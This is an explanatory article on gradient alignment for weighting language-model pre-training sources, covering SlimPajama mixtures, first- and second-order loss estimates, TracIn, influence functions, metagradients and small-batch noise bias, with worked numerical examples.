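# Gradient alignment between data sources: predicting transfer and weighting pre-training corpora

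## Data sources, gradients and the meaning of transfer

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, a long first phase in which it is trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This collection, called the pre-training corpus, includes web pages, program code, books and scientific papers. Developers have to decide how much of each to use, and the choice matters because training on one kind of text can improve or worsen the model's predictions on another.

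Gradient alignment is one signal for making that decision. At any moment in training, training on a given kind of text would move the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in some direction. If the directions for two kinds of text agree, a small training step on one should also lower the error on the other. Several methods therefore give more weight to data whose direction agrees with that of the data the developers care about. "Alignment" here means agreement in direction between two vectors and is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values.

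### Sources and mixture weights

Developers usually divide a corpus by origin and call each part a source or a domain. Several experiments below use *SlimPajama* (2023), an open corpus of 627 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, made it from RedPajama, a corpus of 1.21 trillion tokens, by removing very short documents and near-duplicates, both within each source and between sources. Removing duplicates between sources matters when studying transfer, because if the same web page appears in two sources, training on one is partly training on the other.

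Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SlimPajama-DC*, give its composition:

| Source | Content | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl | general web pages | 52.2% |
| C4 | a cleaned selection of web pages | 26.7% |
| GitHub | program code | 5.2% |
| arXiv | scientific papers | 4.6% |
| Books | books | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | encyclopaedia articles | 3.8% |
| StackExchange | questions and answers, many of them technical | 3.3% |

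A developer does not have to keep these proportions. Mixture weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each weight is the probability of drawing the next training example from the corresponding one of the $k$ sources. If GitHub has a weight of 0.2, about a fifth of the training examples come from GitHub, regardless of its share of the corpus.

Proportional sampling uses the shares in the table as weights. The uniform baseline, also called stratified sampling, draws equally from every source, which for SlimPajama means 14.3% each. CommonCrawl then drops from over half to a seventh, StackExchange more than quadruples, and a run of 627 billion tokens would go through StackExchange's 21 billion tokens more than four times. Even so, the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counts both rules as strong baselines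 because they take almost no extra compute and behave predictably. A more sophisticated method has to outperform them to justify the compute it adds.

### Loss, gradients and a training step

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

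Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, trained a 684-million-parameter model on SlimPajama with its seven sources weighted equally. The model's perplexity on held-out text ranged from 3.9 on GitHub to 49.1 on C4, with arXiv at 8.1 and Wikipedia at 12.0. The low figure for GitHub mostly reflects how repetitive code is. They report an average of 16.5, which is the exponential of the mean loss over the seven sources. The arithmetic mean of the seven perplexities would be 24.7, and the three hardest sources would dominate it.

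Write the model's parameters as one long list of numbers, $\theta$. The gradient of the loss on source $i$, written $\nabla L_i(\theta)$, is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching parameter increased a little. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every parameter a short way against its entry:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

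The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. With a gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the first parameter falls by 0.03 and the second by 0.04. When training draws on several sources, their gradients combine according to the mixture weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Changing the weights therefore changes the direction of the step. Real training runs estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples, and most use an optimiser that rescales it before the step. Both practices complicate gradient alignment.

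### Inner product and cosine similarity

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$ is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. That of $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ is zero, which means the vectors are at right angles. That of $(3, 4)$ and $(1, -2)$ is $-5$, and if these were the gradients of two sources, researchers would call this a gradient conflict.

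The inner product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Doubling $b$ to $(8, 6)$ doubles its inner product with $a$ to 48, although $b$ still points the same way. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the inner product by both lengths. Both $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ have length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. It stays at 0.96 after the doubling, and it always lies between $-1$ and $1$. Fan and colleagues use "gradient alignment" to mean the inner product without this division, so a source with a long gradient can score highly even if its direction matches only moderately well.

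### Transfer is a comparison between two runs

Does GitHub help a model predict Wikipedia? One trained model cannot settle that. Transfer from a source $s$ to a target $t$ (the data or task on which the developers want low loss) is a counterfactual quantity, the difference between two training runs at equal compute:

$$\text{transfer}(s \to t) = L_t(\text{trained without } s) - L_t(\text{trained with } s)$$

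A positive value means that the source helped, and a negative value is called negative transfer. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) defined negative transfer formally for classifiers as occurring when an algorithm has a higher expected loss on the target with the source data than without them. They required the same algorithm in both cases because, in a comparison with the best possible method that uses only target data, a difference between algorithms could be mistaken for harm from the source.

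Their "without" condition deletes the source data. In pre-training, deletion would also shorten the run, so keeping compute equal requires replacing the deleted data, and the measured effect depends on the replacement. Shen and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on different mixtures, using 330 billion tokens for each. The model trained on 75.8% CommonCrawl and 24.2% GitHub averaged 38.5 on four standard benchmarks. The average was 37.6 when Wikipedia replaced GitHub and 38.5 with CommonCrawl alone. GitHub therefore scored 0.9 points higher than Wikipedia and no higher than additional CommonCrawl. With one model per mixture, a 0.9-point difference is weak evidence about code itself, but the comparison shows why a claim that GitHub helps needs to specify what it replaces.

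Fan and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters with C4 as the target and 50 million tokens of it available. Drawing equally from the other six sources gave a perplexity of 89.6 on C4, and adding C4 as a seventh equal source lowered it to 70.7. Leaving C4 out and weighting the other six with their method, which measured a strong affinity between C4 and CommonCrawl, gave 64.0. Whether training on C4 improved results on C4 therefore depended on which mixture it was compared with.

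Whether a data source replaces other data or is added to it does not always change its measured effect. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of C4 and GitHub code in two settings. In the competitive setting, code replaced language within a fixed total of 132 billion tokens. In the additive setting, code was added to 132 billion language tokens, and the resulting models were compared with language-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. In both settings, more code improved the translation of sentences into logical formulas and harmed performance on tasks that require linguistic or factual knowledge. The effect on multi-digit arithmetic was less consistent. Accuracy peaked at 40–50% code in the competitive setting but rose modestly throughout the additive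 setting, which stopped at 50% code and so could have missed a later decline.

Even the bookkeeping can flip a sign. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer between languages by training one model on a target language alone and another on an even mix of source and target. If the first model takes $d$ tokens to reach some loss on the target language and the second takes $d_{\text{bi}}$, their score is

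$$\text{score}(s \to t) = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

A score of zero means that both models needed the same number of target-language tokens, which for the mixed model is half its total. A score of 0.5 counts as positive transfer, yet the mixed model needed one and a half times as many tokens in total, and so more compute, to reach the same loss. Under the equal-compute definition above, the added source made the model worse.

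### Length of training, and what to measure

A data source can help early in training and hurt later. For eight languages, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a checkpoint (a saved model) already trained on some 400 languages. The models that started from the checkpoint performed better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, even though the comparison did not count the checkpoint's earlier training.

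The amount of target data matters in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained models on English text and then on Python code, and estimated how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to do as well. For a model of 40 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python, the additional amount was roughly a thousand times what it had. The advantage shrank as Python became plentiful. While Python was scarce, having ten times more of it raised the additional amount needed from scratch by only about half. With more than 100 million characters, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare the pre-trained parameters to a bad starting point that the model has trouble recovering from. They trained on one source after the other, whereas a mixture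 interleaves them, so the size of the effect may be different in a mixture.

Transfer can be measured by loss or by task accuracy, and the two can disagree. Among the mixtures of Shen and colleagues, the one with 24.2% code had the lowest training loss, while a model trained only on a separate web corpus had the highest loss and the best benchmark average, 41.0. These losses are not directly comparable, because each was measured on the model's own training mixture and code is easy to predict. A fairer test holds the target fixed. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports such a test for English-to-French translation. As the amount of pre-training data grew, the loss on the translation data kept falling, but when the pre-training data matched the task poorly, measures of translation quality could get worse at some points. Gradient alignment uses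 gradients of the loss, so any prediction it makes is about loss and applies to accuracy only as far as accuracy follows loss.

### The price of measuring transfer directly

The ideal mixture weights are those that give the lowest target loss once training is over. In symbols, with $\theta(\alpha)$ for the parameters that a full run with weights $\alpha$ produces, a developer wants

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(\alpha)\big)$$

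Each evaluation of that function requires a training run. For seven sources, weights in steps of ten percentage points allow 8,008 mixtures. Measuring sources in pairs takes fewer runs, but still many. Longpre and colleagues needed 10 single-language and 45 two-language runs to fill a ten-by-ten table. The same design would take 28 runs for SlimPajama's sources and 741 for the 38 languages they wanted to cover, so they estimated most of the larger table from 38 fine-tuning runs, which take less compute. Petty and colleagues estimated that repeating their pre-training would take one of Google's TPU chips about 750 days, even though their models were small for the time. Many researchers therefore use a proxy model, a small model trained only to find weights for a larger one, but Chen and colleagues note that its behaviour only approximates that of the large model.

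Gradients take far less computation. The alignment matrix requires only one gradient for each of the seven sources, all computed on the same model at the same point in training, with no second training run. Its off-diagonal entries are the 21 pairwise inner products of these gradients, and its diagonal entries are their seven squared lengths.

However, the matrix describes a single set of parameters, while transfer accumulates over billions of tokens. The matrix is also symmetric, because the inner product of GitHub with Wikipedia equals that of Wikipedia with GitHub, but measured transfer is often asymmetric. Longpre and colleagues compared transfer in both directions across language pairs, using estimated scores for most pairs. They found almost no correlation between how much one language helps another and how much it is helped in return ($r = -0.11$), though transfer was nearly symmetric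 for closely related pairs such as French and Spanish.

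## Why an inner product estimates the effect of one training step

At a single set of parameters, each entry of the alignment matrix, multiplied by the learning rate, estimates how much one small training step on one source lowers the loss on another. The estimate follows from a few lines of calculus, and most doubts about gradient alignment concern what this derivation leaves out.

### One step on one source

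Suppose that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one gradient-descent step on source $j$. The parameters move by

$$\delta = -\eta\,\nabla L_j(\theta)$$

Taylor's theorem describes how a smooth loss responds to a short move. For the target loss,

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta + \delta) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \langle \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta),\, \delta \rangle + \text{remainder}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which here adds up the effects of all the parameters' moves on the target loss. The remainder shrinks with the square of the length of the move, so halving a short step roughly quarters it. Putting the first line into the second and dropping the remainder gives

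$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_j(\theta),\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \rangle$$

A positive inner product predicts a fall in the target loss, and a negative one, called a gradient conflict, predicts a rise. The estimate uses the inner product rather than cosine similarity because a source with a longer gradient moves the parameters further, so its step has a larger effect. Cosine similarity would rank the sources correctly if every training step had the same length.

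Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked this prediction on a network of 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at individual training steps with the actual change. The correlation was 0.978, so the neglected remainder did little harm to the predictions in this test. However, the network is far smaller than a language model, and a high correlation does not guarantee that the predicted and actual changes match in size.

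*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation to choose examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. It looks for the parameter change with the largest predicted fall in target loss, and caps the length of that change so that the approximation stays valid. It also limits how much the change may alter the model's outputs on a set of reference prompts, because the target gradient contains no information about behaviour outside the target. Without the limit on outputs, the best change points directly opposite the target gradient, and the method reduces to gradient alignment alone.

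### One step on a mixture

When a step draws on all $k$ sources, the move is $-\eta \sum_j \alpha_j \nabla L_j(\theta)$. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \approx -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = \langle \nabla L_j(\theta),\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \rangle$$

Source $j$ has score $s_j$. Because the weights sum to one, giving more to one source means taking some from another. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ from source $i$ to source $j$ changes the predicted target loss by $-\eta\,\varepsilon\,(s_j - s_i)$. If GitHub scores 2 and CommonCrawl scores 5, a step on either lowers the predicted target loss, but moving ten percentage points of weight from CommonCrawl to GitHub shrinks the predicted drop by $0.3\eta$. At equal compute, even a source with a positive inner product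 therefore gives positive transfer only if it scores higher than whatever it replaces.

The formula is linear in the weights, so the largest predicted fall in loss always comes from giving the whole step to the source with the highest score. In *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024) prove that if the target data are a mixture of the sources, the weights of that mixture are a solution to the full problem, provided that training runs until it has minimised the loss. For a target made up equally of books and code, equal weights on books and code are therefore optimal, but the one-step formula would put all the weight on whichever currently scores higher. In *DoGE*, Fan and colleagues replace the neglected remainder with a penalty on changes to the weights, which keeps the weights from jumping to a single source.

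### When the target is all the sources together

Many developers want low loss on every source and have no narrower target. The target loss is then the sum of the source losses, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Fan and colleagues split the resulting score into two parts:

$$s_j = \Big\langle \nabla L_j,\, \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla L_i \Big\rangle = \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} \langle \nabla L_j,\, \nabla L_i \rangle}_{\text{influence on the other sources}} + \underbrace{\lVert \nabla L_j \rVert^2}_{\text{own squared gradient length}}$$

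In the alignment matrix, this score is the sum of row $j$, and the second part is the diagonal entry, which is never negative and can dominate the sum. If three sources have gradients $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(1, -2)$, the gradients add up to $(8, 5)$ and the scores are 44, 47 and −2. The third score is negative because that source's inner products with the other two are −5 and −2, which together outweigh its squared length of 5.

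Suppose the third gradient is six times as long, $(6, -12)$, but points in the same direction. Its conflicts with the other two become six times as strong, but its squared length becomes thirty-six times as large, at 180. The scores change to 19, 37 and 138, so the source that harms both of the others now ranks highest. This ranking is correct for the sum of the three losses, because a small enough step on the third source would lower its own loss by more than it raised the other two combined. It would still be a bad result for a developer who cares about the other two sources.

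Fan and colleagues call the second part "domain difficulty" and interpret a long gradient as a sign that the model has not yet learnt the source well enough. That is one possible cause, but the squared length measures only how fast the source's own loss would fall at this moment, which does not guarantee a large reduction over further training. If the target lies outside the corpus, the second part disappears and only the inner product with the target remains.

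### The second-order correction

The largest piece of the neglected remainder depends on curvature. The Hessian of the target loss, $H_{\text{target}}$, is the table of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. Including it gives

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_j,\, \nabla L_{\text{target}} \rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L_j^{\top} H_{\text{target}}\, \nabla L_j$$

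If the target loss curves upwards along the source's gradient, the second-order term is positive and the loss falls by less than the inner product predicts. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so it is negligible for short steps but can outweigh the inner product's estimate for long ones.

In an example with one parameter, the target loss is $5\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the source loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + 2)^2$, which is lowest at −2. Training starts at $\theta = 1$, where the target loss is 5. The target gradient is $10\theta = 10$ and the source gradient is $\theta + 2 = 3$, so the inner product is 30. The second derivative of the target loss is 10, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \times 3 \times 10 \times 3 = 45\eta^2$. Because the target loss is quadratic, one step on the source loss lowers it by exactly $30\eta - 45\eta^2$.

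| Learning rate | Predicted fall in target loss | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.2955 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | −15 (a rise) |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the prediction is off by 1.5%. With a learning rate of 1, the step overshoots the target's minimum and lands at −2, where the target loss is 20. The predicted fall of 30 was impossible because the loss started at only 5.

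The correction also breaks the symmetry of the alignment matrix. A step on the target data would change the source loss by $-30\eta + 50\eta^2$, while a step on the source data would change the target loss by $-30\eta + 45\eta^2$. Curvature is therefore one possible cause of the asymmetric transfer between languages.

Even when steps are small, an inner product measured once at the start may not describe the whole run. In the same example, with the learning rate kept at 0.01, continued training on the source alone lowers the target loss for about 40 steps, until $\theta$ reaches 0, and then raises it. After 110 steps the target loss is above its starting value, and it approaches 20 as $\theta$ settles at −2. The inner product computed at each step predicts that step's effect nearly correctly throughout, but it changes from positive at the start to negative by step 45.

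### Adding up inner products along the run

An obvious repair is to recompute the inner product as training proceeds and add up the results. Garima and colleagues built their method, TracIn, on this idea. They begin with an exact identity. If every training step uses a single example, credit that example with the fall in the test loss during the step. The credits of all examples then add up to the total fall over the run. Replacing each actual fall with its first-order estimate gives the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$:

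$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \langle \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \rangle$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the steps $t$ that used $z$. When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example's inner product is divided by $b$. For sources, the equivalent sum is $\sum_t \eta_t\, \alpha_j\, \langle \nabla L_j(\theta_t), \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_t) \rangle$. In the one-parameter example with steps of 0.01, the sum over the whole run is −14.8, which corresponds to a rise of 14.8 in the target loss, close to the true rise of 15.

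An exact version would need the parameters at every step. Garima and colleagues instead sum the inner products over saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint matters because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. On the handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) make the more basic objection that the idealised version assumes batches of one example and plain gradient descent, while almost nobody trains large models that way.

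TracIn also provides some evidence about the gradient-length term. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranked all the images by self-influence. An image's self-influence is the inner product of its gradient with itself, which is the squared gradient length, summed over checkpoints. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, so a long gradient was a good marker of bad data. The experiment concerns single images, not whole text sources, but it is a reason to doubt that a source with a long gradient should always get more weight.

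### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

TracIn divides up the change in loss along the path that training actually took. Transfer compares two different paths. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, are closer to that comparison. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the total training loss, where its gradient is zero. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on source $j$ and train to the new minimum. There the two gradients must cancel:

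$$\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L_j(\theta) = 0$$

To first order, the minimum has moved by $-\varepsilon\, H_{\text{train}}^{-1} \nabla L_j$, where $H_{\text{train}}$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The target loss therefore changes by

$$-\varepsilon\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H_{\text{train}}^{-1}\, \nabla L_j$$

Placing an inverse Hessian between the two gradients estimates the effect of giving the source extra weight and retraining fully, rather than taking one step. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the training loss has high curvature and more to those in which it has low curvature, which can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and that the source gradient is $(5, 1)$ and the target gradient is $(5, -4)$. Their inner product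 is $25 - 4 = 21$, so one step on the source lowers the target loss. With the inverse Hessian, the result is $25/100 - 4/1 = -3.75$, so extra weight on the source followed by full retraining raises it. The sign changes because the rest of the training data quickly pull the model back along the first parameter, which removes nearly all of the benefit, but pull it back little along the second, where the harm accumulates.

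Influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which researchers have to approximate because the Hessian of even a 124-million-parameter model has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. The derivation also assumes that training has converged, which Garima and colleagues note is rarely true of modern networks.

Garima and colleagues' third objection to influence functions concerns duplicates. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so influence functions assign each copy little importance. TracIn credits both, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage because the copies together do matter. For mixture weights, the opposite view seems more convincing, because adding more of a source gains little if the other sources already supply what it contains, however well its gradient matches the target.

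### Good steps and bad runs

Recomputing the scores at every step avoids the mistake in the one-parameter example, but choosing the best step each time can still produce a poor training run.

An inner product scores a source at zero if its only benefit is to make another source useful later. Suppose a toy model has three parameters, $x$, $y$ and $z$, all starting at zero, and a target loss of $10 - xy - z$. Each of three sources raises one of the parameters by 1 per step. At the start, only the $z$ source has a positive score. Training on it leaves $x$ and $y$ at zero, so recomputing the scores after each step gives the same result. Choosing the highest-scoring source each time therefore means training only on the $z$ source, and six steps lower the loss from 10 to 4. Three steps on the $x$ source and three on the $y$ source would have lowered it to 1, even though every one-step prediction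 for the $z$ source was exactly right.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found a related failure when tuning the learning rate and momentum (the share of earlier steps that an optimiser carries over into the next one). They analysed a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters, noisy gradients and very unequal curvature. They compared a greedy schedule, in which the learning rate and momentum at each step minimised the loss after that step, with a schedule tuned to minimise the loss after 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended at an expected loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for the long-term schedule and 42.19 for a fixed learning rate and momentum.

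The greedy schedule failed because it cut the learning rate too early. A lower learning rate reduces the random jumping along steep directions, so the loss drops at once. After that, the steps are too short to make progress along the flat directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. The long-term schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps, with a worse loss during that time, and only then reduced it. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 had a training loss more than a thousand times that of one tuned for the full length, though the gap in classification error was smaller.

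In their quadratic model, the bias needs both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the long-term one. Wu and colleagues did not study data weights, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to them. The same mechanism is plausible there, because a source that quickly fixes steep, easily learnt features would score well at each step, while one that makes slow progress on flat directions would score poorly. The toy model with $x$, $y$ and $z$ also shows that greedy data choices can go wrong even without noise.

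No proof rules this out for the methods in use. Fan, Grangier and Ablin state the approximations they make to get from the full problem to the inner product. They replace the fully trained model with the model after one step, replace its target loss with the first-order estimate, and compute the gradients on small batches. Most convergence proofs for such two-level problems assume that the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which a neural network's loss is not. The evidence for greedy weighting in pre-training therefore has to come from experiments.

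### Differentiating through the whole run

The alternative is to calculate how the final target loss responds to each weight, with every later step taken into account. Researchers call this derivative a metagradient. For plain gradient descent with fixed weights and $T$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\theta_T)}{\partial \alpha_j} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \Big[ (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1}) \Big] \nabla L_j(\theta_t)$$

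Here $H_s$ is the Hessian of the mixture's loss at step $s$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product in square brackets describes how later training transforms a small parameter change made at step $t$. TracIn omits this product and uses the target gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end of training.

The formula connects the two earlier ones. With a single step, the product is empty, leaving an ordinary inner product between the source and target gradients. If the model sits at a minimum and training continues for a very long time, the repeated products add up to the inverse Hessian, giving the influence function. The effect can change sign within a few steps. In the example with gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -4)$ and a learning rate of 0.01, extra weight on the source lowers the target loss if training lasts up to six steps, but raises it if training lasts longer.

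Computing a metagradient requires going backwards through the training run, but storing the model at every step would take far too much memory. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save only some states and recreate the others by repeating parts of the run. This repetition is equivalent to $1 + \log_k(T)$ training runs, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $k$ is a constant that the user chooses. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 steps, that is five runs, with storage for a few dozen states. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that in practice one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One metagradient covers all the data weights but only one target. It applies only at the current weights, so improving them takes a series of metagradients.

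Engstrom and colleagues also found that ordinary training procedures often produced infinite or useless metagradients, because the final model varied erratically with tiny changes in the training setup. They had to modify the training itself. For an image classifier, they widened the network, moved its normalisation layers and scaled down its outputs, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

With those changes, Engstrom and colleagues used the method to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a Google language model, and compared the result with LESS, which selects data by gradient alignment. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, their selection reached 36.7% accuracy, against 35.2% both for LESS and for training on all the data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it reached 42.5%, against 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for all the data. The gains are modest, but they come from a direct comparison between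 a whole-run method and one based on gradient alignment.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with those predicted from metagradients. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. The best existing methods, which approximate influence functions, reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The comparison somewhat favours metagradients, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training and made predictions for one particular model, whereas the older methods estimate an average over many runs. They did not test TracIn, but Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, group it with these older methods,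 whose estimates have often matched real retraining poorly.

Metagradients are also a linear approximation, but in the data weights, so even they became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. Choosing a mixture often involves larger changes, such as moving from proportional to uniform weights on SlimPajama.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, compromise between one step and a whole run by differentiating through long segments, typically 5–10% of training, and updating the data weights after each one. They tested this on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score chatbot responses, using a set of expert judgements on science, mathematics and coding as the target. Their weights gave a held-out loss of 0.578, against 0.619 for the best method that scored examples and kept only the top ones.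 TracIn did worse than both. When they kept only a small share of the data, TracIn tended to select long responses, which may have taught the model to judge by length.

Most relevant here, they found that shortening the segments to nearly a single step "significantly harms" performance, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of data weighting. Gradient alignment uses exactly a one-step horizon. Their method needed at least four complete training runs before it offered a better trade-off than the alternatives. However, weights learnt with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer could run the search on a small model.

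Seven targets would normally require seven passes back through training. But one pass can handle any weighted sum of targets, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues use this to estimate the full table of effects from fewer passes than there are targets. They tested the method on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. If the developer only wants low total loss over all the sources, one pass is enough, because the total is itself a weighted sum.

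Ilyas is an author of all four of these metagradient works, so the evidence comes largely from one line of research. None of the experiments sets mixture weights for the sources of a language model's pre-training corpus, but they show that the one-step approximation can lose important information and that recovering it requires several training runs.

### Six assumptions

Using one inner product to choose training data for a language model requires all of the following:

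1. **Small steps.** The curvature term must be small compared with the inner product. Sources that score close to zero are the most exposed, since the inner product nearly vanishes there and the curvature term does not.

2. **Plain gradient descent.** The derivation assumes that the parameters move directly against the source's gradient. Optimisers such as Adam and Muon change that direction, and momentum mixes in the gradients of earlier batches. The target gradient then needs to be compared with the actual move.

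3. **Low noise.** The formulas use the gradient over an entire source. With small batches, random error can hide or reverse a weak alignment.

4. **One step stands for many.** Either the scores must stay roughly constant, or frequent updates must keep up with them. In addition, no source may owe much of its value to what it makes possible later.

5. **Training gradients stand for unseen data.** On the first pass through a large source, every batch is new text. On later passes, a step may lower the loss by memorising. Small target sets carry the same risk: Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they adjusted 270,679 example counts to suit a handful of target samples. Seven mixture weights leave much less room for this.

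6. **Loss stands for ability.** Driss and colleagues measured what the difference between the two can cost. They wanted reward models that rank chatbots in the same order as human voters do. Without data weights, the rank correlation with the human order was 0.541. Weights that minimised the loss on target data raised it to 0.565, and weights chosen for the ranking itself raised it to 0.625.

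## Estimating gradient alignment: noise, scale and cost

The derivation assumes that every source has one known gradient. Computing that gradient exactly would take a full pass through the source, which for CommonCrawl means processing more than 300 billion tokens at a single set of parameters. Researchers instead draw a small batch of examples from each source, average their gradients and take inner products of the averages. This adds random error to every entry of the alignment matrix and can also add systematic error to the diagonal.

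### What a small batch does to the score

The measured gradient of source $i$ is the true gradient plus an error, $\hat g_i = \nabla L_i + \varepsilon_i$. The error has mean zero over random batches. The total per-example variance, $\sigma_i^2$, is the expected squared distance between one example's gradient and the gradient of the whole source. For a batch of $B$ independent examples, the expected squared length of the error is $\sigma_i^2 / B$.

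If two sources have independent batches, their errors are unrelated and the measured inner product is correct on average. This fails for a source's product with itself when the same batch supplies both sides:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla L_i \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{B}$$

The measured squared length now includes the square of the error, which cannot average out because it is never negative. Take a source with a squared gradient length of 1, a variance of 256 and a batch of 64. The measured value averages $1 + 256/64 = 5$ instead of 1. A source with an equally long gradient and a quarter of the variance averages 2, so the first source scores higher only because it is noisier. A batch of 1,024 would reduce its average from 5 to 1.25 but take sixteen times the computation.

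This matters most when the target is all the sources together, because each source's score then includes its own squared gradient length. Separate batches for the two sides remove the bias. So does keeping one batch and leaving out every example's product with itself. With $g_a$ for the gradient of example $a$, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \langle g_a, g_b \rangle = \frac{B\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 - \text{mean of } \lVert g_a \rVert^2}{B-1}$$

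In the example, single gradients have an average squared length of $1 + 256 = 257$, and the corrected estimate averages $(64 \times 5 - 257)/63 = 1$.

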